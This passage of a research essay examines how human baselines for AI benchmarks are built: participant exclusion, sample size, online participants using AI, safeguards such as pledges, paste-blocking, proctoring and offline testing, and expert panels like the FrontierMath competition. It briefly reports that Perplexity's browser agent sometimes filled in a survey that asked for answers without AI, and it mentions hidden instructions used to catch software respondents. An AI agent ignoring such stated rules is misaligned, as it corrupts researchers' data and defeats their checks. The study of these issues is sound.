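A similar rule would have had a larger effect on H-ARC. LeGris and colleagues kept participants who solved nothing, 8.6% of the training group and 16.7% of the evaluation group. Excluding them could have raised the averages to as much as 83% and 77%, well above the optimistic estimates for dropouts. Some of these people were probably clicking through for the fee, but others may have tried hard and failed, or given up after one task. A score cutoff removes them all, and removing those who tried and failed makes the baseline too high.

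Checks made before the test avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues admitted only Prolific users who had completed more than 50 tasks with an approval rate above 99% and who passed three validation questions. These rules don't depend on how well someone does on the test, but they still favor experienced, careful survey takers, who may well be better than average at spotting errors in a worked solution. Sun and colleagues do not report how many people failed the validation questions, so the effect is hard to estimate.

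In the KUMO study, Lin and colleagues excluded, and did not pay, anyone who gave random answers in a very short time. Speed is a reasonable sign of carelessness, especially in a game that requires reading a guidebook, but someone who finds the easy games obvious may also be fast. Lin and colleagues don't report the time cutoff or how many people they excluded.

*AwarenessBench* replaced five people, including three of the 15 high-school students it had recruited. The high-school group already had the lowest average, which might have been lower still with the original members. One of the screening filters, as the paper describes it, flags people whose accuracy differs significantly from random guessing. That would flag people who did well and miss people who guessed. If the researchers applied the rule in this form, the manual review that followed presumably caught the problem.

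VisReason chose graduate students with complementary strengths and gave each of them questions in their strong areas. Selecting people for individual questions in this way can raise the average score. Suppose one volunteer would solve 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and 50% of the photo-location questions, and another the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 70%, and randomly assigning the questions between them would also give an average of 70%. If each got only their best subject, they would average 90%. The published 71.4% is therefore probably higher than the same ten people would have averaged on the whole benchmark.

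### Many people or many items

With a fixed budget, researchers can have many people answer a few items each, which makes the average more reliable, or have a few people answer every item, which makes it possible to compare individuals.

The average depends on who happens to take part. The six students who took the MATH test scored between 40% and 90%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 19 points. The typical error from who takes part is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For a population that varies as much as those students, this error is about 9 points with four people, 6 with ten and 3 with 30, and having each person answer more items does not reduce it. In the mathematics study, each participant solved only three problems, so luck with the problems adds some error, but with 195 people the total would still be only about two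 points.

Such short tests measure individual ability poorly, though. In H-ARC, 40% of participants solved every training task they attempted, but this does not show that 40% of people could solve all 400. Someone with an 80% chance of solving each task would solve five out of five about a third of the time. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of people a model outperforms, which is hard to do with five items per person because many participants will tie at 100%.

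The number of people who answer each item also matters. Lin and colleagues kept one human run for each of their 500 KUMO games. One run per game is enough to calculate an average, but not to tell whether a particular game is hard for people or one student did unusually badly. In StateSight, 30 people answered the same 60 items. On 19 of the items, at least 80% of people answered correctly, and both AI models that Lin tested failed five of those 19. These five items are a better guide to what the models lack than the difference between two averages.

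The drawback of that design is a short test. Lin's participants saw 20 items of each type, while the models answered 300, so Lin treats the gaps between people and models as descriptive. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off, so the results show little about the models' best performance.

Asking people to answer everything also makes the sessions long. Participants in Ahn and colleagues' study worked for up to two hours, during which they began their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. The 153 questions in *AwarenessBench* took as long as five hours, and the instructions recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. Some errors in such long sessions come from tiredness, which does not affect models.

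A good compromise is to give each person a small random selection of items and recruit enough people for the selections to overlap. The mathematics study did this, and each of its 240 items received about ten answers although nobody had to do more than 12. Half the participants solved problems first and the other half graded first, so that tiredness would not lower performance on only one task.

### What four to ten volunteers can support

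A handful of volunteers can find broken items. If four capable people all give the same answer and the answer key disagrees, the key is probably wrong. A group this small is less reliable for showing that an item is too hard. If half of all people can solve an item, four volunteers will still all fail it about 6% of the time, so on a test with 200 such items, about 12 would look unsolvable.

Small groups can also be enough to show very large gaps. The ten VisReason volunteers scored 71.4%, and the best model tested at the time scored 47.5%. This 24-point gap is much larger than the typical sampling error of about 6 points. However, that error estimate assumes a random sample, and the volunteers were graduate students from the researchers' own institution, working on their strongest subjects. The result is evidence that such students beat the models of the time on such questions, but it is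 little evidence of how the general public would do.

The researchers say they collected the human score to put the models' results in context and to confirm that people can reliably solve the questions. They only partly achieved the second aim, because the volunteers' scores ranged from 81.7% on finding a target in an image to 45.6% on Sudoku, even though each subject was given to people who were good at it. The pooled figure does not show whether the Sudoku puzzles were flawed, too difficult or too time-consuming.

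Lin makes the most careful claim in the five studies. The 30 adults in StateSight are a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and Lin states that their results test whether the items make sense to people and do not estimate a population's ability. On that reading, 64.3% on the grid puzzles is good evidence that people can understand the task, but it is not an estimate of how well people in general perform.

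*AwarenessBench* describes its 36 participants as an intuitive reference point and says that larger groups would be useful. Some of its conclusions go further, including that human performance is tightly clustered. The paper bases this on the three groups of 12 people differing by an average of about 9 points on each ability, while the 18 models differ by 45. This compares group averages with individual models, and averages vary much less than individuals do. Averaging the models in three groups of six would have made them look more alike too.

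Part of the human score in *AwarenessBench* is also an assumption. Three people in a pilot study answered every question correctly on recognizing one's own writing and recognizing misuse, so the researchers dropped these questions from the human test and gave all three groups 100% on them. They left out two other abilities that do not apply to people. If the paper's usual weights apply to the remaining abilities, the two assumed scores contribute almost 19 of each group's 63 to 67 points. The assumed score for recognizing one's own writing also makes up half of the human score for self-awareness, one of the two areas where the paper reports the largest human lead over typical models.

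Sun and colleagues conclude from the mathematics study that people outperform most models at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer. Their participants scored 74.5%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.4%. But the comparison is biased in favor of people, because the researchers chose grade-school problems to suit the participants, while the models' scores also cover harder competition problems, on which the models do worse. A more reliable result is that the same participants were only about 6 points worse at spotting bad reasoning than at solving problems. An unusually careful sample would probably do better at both tasks, so selection should affect the difference less than it affects either score.

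In the KUMO study, Lin and colleagues mostly compare models with "university-level" performance, which accurately describes their 92 students from 72 universities, 82 of them undergraduates. But they also suggest that current models could replace humans in many simple reasoning tasks. This claim is about workers in real jobs, but the evidence comes from people under 30 playing an unfamiliar game with an English guidebook.

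## Keeping AI tools out of the test

Most of the smaller studies in the previous section banned AI tools or internet use, but researchers cannot check whether people working alone at home follow the rule. How much cheating distorts a baseline depends on how many people use AI and how well the AI performs on the test.

### How often online participants use AI

The most direct evidence comes from participants' chatbot records. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. A submission is one person's entry in one study. All the workers used ChatGPT at least once a week. When someone had messaged ChatGPT during a study, an AI classifier judged whether the reply had supplied or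 materially contributed to an answer. It found such help in 7,100 submissions, or about 1%.

Even so, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once. Both figures can be true because the average worker made almost 1,750 submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would be 0.4%.

Far fewer people admit to using AI in studies. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. An indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave 14%. But about 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those weekly users had used it in a study, the true figure would be over 40%. Some people may have forgotten asking ChatGPT a single question across hundreds of studies, and the workers who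 shared their histories may have been heavier users. Still, the gap is large enough that self-reports look unreliable.

For a reasoning test, 1% is probably too low an estimate, because it covers every kind of study, including opinion surveys in which a chatbot would save little effort. About 52% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 3,700, involved help with knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. The paper does not report how many of the 712,930 submissions were for tasks of this kind. The rate on such tasks would be under 2% if they made up a third of all submissions, and about 5% if they made up a tenth. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, and reasoning tests are often both. Bonuses that encourage people to keep working on hard items may also encourage some to open a chatbot.

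The estimate could be too high or too low. Three-quarters of the 408 workers regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not collect. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week are more likely than others to use it in a study.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much higher rates in a single survey. In July and August 2025, they surveyed people about their views on drones and privacy and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organized fraud, since 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses.

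The earliest estimates of AI use by crowd workers are now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers paid $1 to summarize a medical abstract had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The estimate came from a classifier trained to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, and the range depended on how certain the classifier had to be. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of people given the same task on Prolific used AI.

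| Platform and date | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarizing a medical abstract | Wording of the summary | 33% to 46% of 46 summaries |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summarizing a medical abstract | Wording of the summary | 33% to 35% of 168 summaries |
| Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Survey on drones and privacy | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 84% of 49 people |
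| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey on drones and privacy | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 8% of 50 people |
| Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Studies of all kinds | ChatGPT histories | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

Much of the difference comes from the task. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, while many Prolific studies need only a few clicks. The platform matters too, as the drone survey shows. Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over more than three years, so the falling numbers on Prolific do not mean that people have lost interest in AI.

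The measured rate of AI use also depends on the method of detection. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) reported that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That is closer to an upper limit on AI use than an estimate of it, because people copy and paste for other reasons. In the drone survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but Xu and Malkin flagged only 23%.

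For a reasoning test on Prolific, 1% to 8% seems reasonable, with 30% as a pessimistic case. Mechanical Turk looks unusable without extra screening.

### What AI use does to a human score

The table applies the AI contamination formula from the first section to people who would average 60% on their own, assuming that those who use AI take every answer from it.

| Share of participants using AI | AI scores 95% | AI scores 30% |
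|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 8% | 62.8% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 70.5% | 51.0% |
| 84% | 89.4% | 34.8% |

If 1% of participants use a good AI tool, the effect on the average score is too small to matter. At 8%, the error is 2.8 points, about the same as the typical sampling error for 50 people whose scores vary as much as those of the students who took the MATH test. Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink as more people take part. At 30%, it could make a model that scored 68% appear slightly below people when it was actually eight points above them.

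Few people use AI for a whole test, however. In the ChatGPT histories, 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with the chatbot. In the rest, the messages typically spanned 29% of the time spent on the study. If 8% of participants each took 29% of their answers from AI, the recorded score would be only 60.8%.

Participants could also use AI only on the items they cannot solve. Someone who solves 60% of the items alone and uses AI for the other 40% would score 98% if the AI is right on 95% of those. If 8% of participants did this, the recorded average would be 63.0%, slightly higher than if they had used AI for everything. This is close to the worst case for an 8% rate, because people do not always know when they are wrong and the AI may also be less accurate on the hardest items.

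Reporting the median offers little protection against AI use. If unaided scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as the MATH students' scores, and everyone who uses AI ends up in the top half, the median rises by about 2 points when 8% use AI and 11 points when 30% do. The best individual score is even more vulnerable because a single person can determine it. If 1% of people use AI, a panel of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. If 8% do, the chance is over 98%.

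The bias reverses when AI does worse than people, as the table's last column shows. On some tests, its direction could depend on which tool people use. On the everyday causal reasoning questions in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people averaged 71%, while the open-weight model gemma-4-12b scored 61% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. If 71% were the unaided score and 8% of people used a tool as weak as gemma-4-12b, the recorded average would be 70.2%. With a tool as strong as DeepSeek-R1, it would be 72.5%.

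All these calculations assume that people who use AI would otherwise do as well as everyone else, which may not be true. The drone survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. Only 67% of the flagged participants got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Such people could lower a human baseline even on a test that AI does well on.

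### Requests and pledges

The simplest safeguard is to ask people not to use AI, and some recent benchmarks report few other precautions. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a test of reasoning about everyday images, barred its six undergraduate participants from using language models or reverse image search but let them look up specific facts online. *Soohak* (2026) banned language models and, because it allowed web search, also asked participants to avoid AI-assisted search features. The extra request is sensible because an ordinary search can now return an AI-written answer.

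The seven computer science students in *LongReasonArena* (2025) averaged 75%. They could search for solutions and use computational tools as long as they did not run code to solve the whole problem. Their instructions did not mention AI, so we cannot tell whether consulting a chatbot would have broken the rules. A clear rule at least establishes what the score is supposed to measure. *AppSci-Bench* openly allowed an AI coding assistant, so using it was part of the test conditions rather than contamination.

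Asking people not to use AI has a small effect. In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three versions of the instructions and three levels of difficulty in using AI. With no request and no obstacles, the classifier's estimate of AI use was 27.6%. A direct request not to use AI lowered this to 24.0%. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, AI use fell from about 24% with no request to 19% with the direct request. A gentler request to write the summary in one's own words made no detectable difference.

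The request reduced admitted ChatGPT use much more than actual use. Among people who faced no obstacles, the share who later admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. A researcher who relied on these answers would conclude that the request had nearly stopped people from using ChatGPT.

People also have little to lose by ignoring a ban. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and where the worker's own ChatGPT messages showed that the study prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60, presumably without knowing that the workers had used it.

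Researchers can also ask participants to pledge not to use AI. Xu and Malkin told one group of 50 Prolific participants why real human answers mattered, asked them not to use AI, and had them agree to complete the survey without it. They flagged nobody in this group, compared with four people out of 50 in the ordinary version. That is encouraging, but the difference could easily be chance, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the request.

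Both measures may work better on software than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can operate a web browser and fill in a survey on their own. Google's Gemini agent always refused. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 runs but refused every time the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the version with that request 7 times. Newer agents may behave differently, but the request is easy to include.

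### Disabling copy and paste

Blocking copy and paste makes it slower to consult a chatbot. In the Prolific experiment, it lowered estimated AI use from 27.6% to 24.1% on its own, and to 15.8% when combined with a direct request not to use AI. Showing the abstract as an image had a similar effect, lowering estimated use to 21.5% on its own and 15.9% with the request. These results are from July 2023, and images are probably less of an obstacle now that most chatbots can read them.

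On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants used AI when they could not paste, compared with 84% in the ordinary version. The two figures are not directly comparable, because copying and pasting had been the main evidence of AI use. The remaining answers were often useless, with about 29% of participants giving irrelevant answers or just "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions. Another 14% of responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that some people had tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled because the data were worse without it. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking it also removes a useful sign of AI use.

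Rilla and colleagues were more successful on Prolific. After their pilot, they blocked copying and pasting, added standard bot checks, and included a hidden instruction that only software would detect. In the main study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, down from 45%, and 1.6% responded to the hidden instruction. It is unclear how much each measure contributed because the pilot and the main study were not a randomized comparison. A few participants still passed every check and gave identical nonsensical answers.

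Blocking paste does very little to protect the answers in a reasoning test, unlike in a survey, when people only have to choose an option or enter a number, because they have nothing to paste. Blocking copying may still slow people down if the question is long, but not if it is short enough to retype.

### Keystroke and tab records

Recording what people type, copy and paste can identify answers to exclude or examine, though it doesn't stop people from using AI. It identifies these answers fairly well when they are long. Two people who read the drone survey responses without seeing the records suspected AI use in 18% of cases, and the records supported 80% of those suspicions.

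Switching to another browser tab is much weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flags anyone who leaves the survey at least as many times as there are open-ended questions. The rule agreed with their main method for 80% of participants, but assuming that nobody used AI would have agreed for 77%. Their published figures imply that the rule caught only about 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and also flagged about 18 of the other 153 people.

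Unusually fast completion, another traditional warning sign, doesn't help much either. The suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes to answer the questions and the others just over six, although the difference could be due to chance.

Knowing about the recording doesn't seem to deter everyone. The consent form for the drone survey told participants that the researchers would record their typing and clicks, and the Mechanical Turk group still had an 84% rate. They may not have cared, because the survey paid everyone regardless of suspected AI use. For a reasoning test, the records are most useful for deciding whose answers to check more closely. A clean record is weak evidence that a person worked alone, since it covers only the browser they used for the test.

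### Remote proctoring

In remote proctoring, also called remote invigilation, a person or program watches the test taker through a webcam and often also monitors the screen. Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens in online studies and using a locked browser that blocks other programs and websites, but they did not test either measure.

Professional exam bodies have more experience with remote proctoring, and some, including the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), have largely abandoned it. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, it stopped selling most remote on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to test centers from March 2026, citing concerns about security as technology evolves. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, blamed cheating methods, particularly those involving AI, that had outpaced the safeguards,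 according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

The Law School Admission Council made a similar change to the LSAT, a law school admission test that consists largely of reasoning questions. The council's Krinsky announced in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that most people would have to take the test in person from August 2026. The ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that the change followed a scandal over cheating services in the remote test in mainland China. The scandal is evidence that remote tests in general are insecure, but not necessarily that they fail to keep out AI.

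These decisions show that determined people can defeat remote proctoring, but participants in a $10 study may not try, because they have far less to gain from cheating than a law school applicant does. ACCA still offers remote exams in countries without a test center, and LSAT takers can still test remotely if they live far from a center or need certain medical or disability accommodations. Remote proctoring may therefore be good enough for a baseline when the alternative is no supervision.

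Human baselines provide little direct evidence about AI use. In Ahn and colleagues' study of grid puzzles, the group supervised over Zoom did better than the unsupervised group, the opposite of what one might expect if AI had heavily inflated the unsupervised scores. But the groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is very weak evidence about AI use.

### A supervised room

In a supervised room, staff can see the participant's desk, hands and screen. The ARC-AGI studies took place in such rooms, but their published accounts are unclear about the rules on phones and internet access. Supervision is only a partial safeguard if participants have phones on their desks and web browsers open.

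Wearable devices have made it harder to keep AI tools out of tests. The head of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has warned about smart glasses (Kenney, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, 2026). By late November, Ofqual had told exam boards to train invigilators to deal with wearable technology before the following summer's exams (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026). An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a New Zealand case "the tip of the iceberg" and warned that a ban would not be enough.

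A researcher testing 30 people for a flat fee has a much easier task than the organizers of a national exam, who have to plan for thousands of candidates with strong reasons to cheat. The researcher can ask everyone at the door about electronic glasses, watches and earbuds. Staff still need to know what these devices look like, and should have a plan for anyone who can't see the test without their prescription smart glasses.

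### Offline administration

In an offline test, participants work on paper or on locked devices without network access, and nothing else in the room can connect to an AI tool.

Paper tests suit multiple-choice questions, short numerical answers and many grid puzzles. Each participant receives a numbered booklet with their own random selection of items, so that neighbors cannot easily copy and people from a morning session cannot tell an afternoon group all the answers. Before handing out the booklets, staff collect phones, watches and other connected devices, and they keep the devices until the session ends, including during breaks. Staff stay in the room throughout and write down anything unusual, such as someone leaving early. At the end, they count the booklets to make sure no items have left the room.

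Someone then has to type the answers into a computer and may make mistakes. If people score 60% on a four-option test and the typist enters 1% of answers incorrectly, the recorded score falls by about half a point. That is slightly more than the score would rise if 1% of participants used a good AI tool. Two people should enter the answers separately and check any disagreements against the booklets.

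Locked devices are better than paper for games and for tests that give feedback after each attempt, such as H-ARC. Researchers load the items in advance, turn off every wireless connection, block other programs and save the answers on the device. They should also check that the device has no AI model installed, because small models can run without the internet. After the session, staff copy the answers to a computer, which avoids the errors of typing up paper answers. Unlike paper, the device also records how long each item took.

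Participants need the same materials as the model where possible. If the model can use a calculator, staff can provide basic calculators in place of people's phones. Participants can't search the web during an offline test, but researchers can give them printed or downloaded reference documents.

The write-up should report how the study kept AI tools out of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to include at least how much time human participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access. For a human baseline, "internet access" is too vague unless the write-up also specifies whether participants could use chatbots and AI search features. Readers also need to know whether staff collected phones and how many people they excluded for breaking the rules.

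The main drawback of supervised testing is its cost. The ARC-AGI-3 study cost about six times as much per attempted item as H-ARC, not counting staff and rent. At that ratio, the money for 200 remote participants would pay for about 30 supervised ones. If scores vary as much as they did on the MATH test, the typical sampling error would be 1.3 points for the remote panel and 3.5 points for the supervised group. In the earlier example, where people average 60% and an AI tool scores 95%, the remote panel is more accurate overall until about 9% of its participants use AI, after which the supervised group is more accurate.

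This calculation is rough, since the two studies used different kinds of items and an offline group from one city may be less representative. But it shows that testing people offline is not always the best use of a limited budget. Testing offline is most valuable when AI does far better than people on the test, or when researchers have no good estimate of how many participants use AI. When AI and people have similar accuracy, AI use hardly affects the average.

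A compromise is to test a large panel remotely and a small group offline, with both recruited from the same population and given the same items. With 200 people at home and 30 offline, the comparison would probably reveal if 30% of the remote panel used AI and inflated its average score by 10 points, but it would not reliably detect a 3-point inflation from 8% using AI.

### Checks after the test

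Researchers who already have their data and cannot repeat the test can still look for signs of AI use. The simplest check is to ask participants, promising that the answer won't affect their pay. This can identify some people who used AI, but a denial is not useful evidence that someone didn't. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, although five had been flagged. In the second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 people had used AI, and 11 of them admitted it.

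Software that detects AI-written text needs text to analyze. Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended questions, but 53% of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. To get text they can check, researchers could ask participants to explain a few of their answers, as LeGris and colleagues did for the grid puzzles, though participants could also use a chatbot to write the explanations.

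Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about the same worker across many studies. This makes sense because a few people account for most of the AI use, and a single study may contain too little evidence to identify them. Research teams usually cannot do this themselves because they see only their own data.

Researchers can also check for AI use by comparing people's answers with those of AI models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* did this because one of its central results was that people and models make similar mistakes, which hidden AI use would also produce. For each of the 142 participants, the paper calculated how closely the person's answers matched those of gemma-3-27b and GPT-4.1. If some participants had been passing on AI answers, they might have formed a separate group with unusually close matches, giving the distribution two peaks. Hartigans' dip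 test, a standard test for more than one peak, found no evidence of this (*p* = 0.43).

That result makes widespread copying from a similar model less likely, but the check could easily miss a small group of copiers. If one participant in ten copied from AI, and the match scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the group averages would have to be more than three standard deviations apart to produce a second peak. People who used AI for only a few of their 55 questions would be even harder to spot. The choice of models is also a weakness. Participants took the test in January 2025, before Google released Gemma 3 in March and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April, so they could only have copied from older models, which might have given noticeably different answers.

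The survey was run in January 2025, when few people had access to AI agents. That is probably better evidence than the dip test that agents did not complete the survey, but it does not rule out ordinary chatbot use. The researchers also excluded 20 of the 162 participants for failing attention checks or averaging less than a second per answer, which removes careless people but not necessarily those using a chatbot.

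Researchers who exclude people based on these checks should report results both before and after the exclusion. Removing people because their answers look too much like a model's will also remove some who are simply good at the test, especially when the model gets nearly everything right. If the average barely changes, readers can trust it more. If it changes a lot, the researchers can report a range, using the same formula in reverse. For example, if the recorded score is 65%, the AI tool scores 95% and the rate of AI use is between zero and 8%, the unaided score would be between 62.4% and 65%.

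## Expert panels, contests and exam records

Testing members of the public works when almost anyone can attempt the items. Tests of research mathematics or contract law need experts, who are scarce and expensive. Researchers can pay a panel of them to meet for an afternoon, or use experts' past exam and contest results.

### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The easiest are at upper-undergraduate level, and even Fields medalists find the hardest ones challenging. On March 30, 2025, its creator, Epoch AI, held a competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to measure how well people do on it. According to the announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, anyone could sign up, but the organizers might have to choose among applicants. About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Epoch AI required participants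 to have evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record.

The teams had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could use laptops, search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and the other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning, and models already had a large advantage in breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed little background or suited the participants' fields. It dropped an eighth general problem because a participant had written it.

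Teams generally solved between three and six of the 23 problems, and the average team scored 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five (22%). Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the teams together solved eight (about 35%). Epoch rightly describes the model and the average team as roughly on par, because they differ by less than one problem. A score of five out of 23 is compatible with a true success rate from 10% to 42%.

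Most of the solved problems were among the easier ones. Epoch rated eight of the 23 as needing no more than undergraduate background. Together, the eight teams solved six of these, while the average team and o4-mini each solved about four. That leaves about two of the other 15 problems solved by the teams together and one by o4-mini. Because almost everyone failed the harder problems, the competition shows little about how people and models compare on them.

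Lack of time probably explains many of the failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or 59 person-minutes per problem, and a team of four had 47. If each problem took three person-hours, a team of five that knew how to solve all of them would have finished only seven or eight. The competition problems may have been quicker, since participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite one. But Epoch thinks it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

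The scoring system encouraged teams to attempt the hard problems. A correct answer earned two points on an advanced problem and one on a general problem, and teams got an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they answered at least one problem correctly. The top three places won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150. A team trying to maximize its points might spend an hour on one advanced problem instead of solving another general one. The published percentages count all problems equally, so they may slightly understate how many problems the teams could have solved if that had been their goal.

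Most teams were about half undergraduates and half specialists, and none had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects, so 19% is too low an estimate for fully staffed teams. The any-solver score of 35% makes up for the missing expertise, but it also gives people up to eight tries at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch's compromise estimate for the competition, 20% to 30%, seems sensible.

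### Reweighting the scores

Epoch also wanted a human score for the whole benchmark. FrontierMath had three difficulty tiers at the time, and the hardest problems made up a far larger share of the competition than of the benchmark. Epoch therefore scored each tier separately and weighted the scores by the tiers' shares of the full benchmark. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the fractions of problems solved in each tier, the adjusted score is 0.2*s*₁ + 0.4*s*₂ + 0.4*s*₃.

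| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark | Effect of one problem on the adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

The adjustment raises the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the any-solver score from 35% to 52%. Epoch therefore estimates that the human baseline for the full benchmark is between 30% and 50%.

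Epoch doubts that the adjustment is reliable. Applying the same weights to o4-mini gave a score of about 37%, but the model scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspects that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most problems in those tiers, and it could not easily correct for this afterwards.

The weights also make the result depend heavily on three problems. The 37% is consistent with a model that solved one Tier 1, two Tier 2 and two Tier 3 problems (5 + 26.7 + 5 = 36.7). Solving one fewer Tier 2 problem would have lowered its adjusted score to 23%.

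o4-mini was a good check on the method because it had been tested on both the competition problems and the full benchmark. If the adjustment overstates people's scores by the same factor as the model's, the teams would have scored roughly 15% to 27% on the full benchmark. This correction is crude, since the problems that are easy for people may differ from those that are easy for models. Still, an estimate of 30% to 50% looks too high for teams working under the competition's time limit.

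### Where models stand on FrontierMath now

After the competition, Epoch thought it likely that models would clearly exceed the human range by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported a best score of 40.7% at the end of the year, which is in the middle of that range. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3.

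In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five. If the 23 competition problems had errors at the same rate, about ten were affected. The changelog does not mention any rescoring of the competition. A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong, so the scores of 19%, 22% and 35% may all be too low.

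This uncertainty matters little for comparisons with current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems harder than those in the competition. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, but that does not seem to explain the result. Claude Fable 5.1, made by its competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the same problems. Epoch AI had also found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems that OpenAI could see and on those it could not.

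Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 significant questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The human score was zero by construction when the benchmark began, so testing a panel of experts would be pointless. The comparison is with everything mathematicians had achieved on these problems over decades. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the official run, with a budget of $300 per problem, and five in total when Epoch allowed more attempts and larger budgets. Each solution had to be a proof that a computer could check, which mathematicians do not normally have to provide.

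### Soohak: five teams and 79 problems

*Soohak*, a collection of newly written problems from olympiad to research level, used a similar design in 2026. Its researchers tested 25 people in five teams of five. One team consisted of computer science majors with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), three of mathematics majors with different contest records, and one of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science. Each participant received $340.

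The teams had a nominal 4.5 hours for 79 problems, 30 of them from the benchmark's hardest part. They could use programming environments, computer algebra systems and internet search, but not language models. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully standardize conditions across sessions and that this may have affected the scores.

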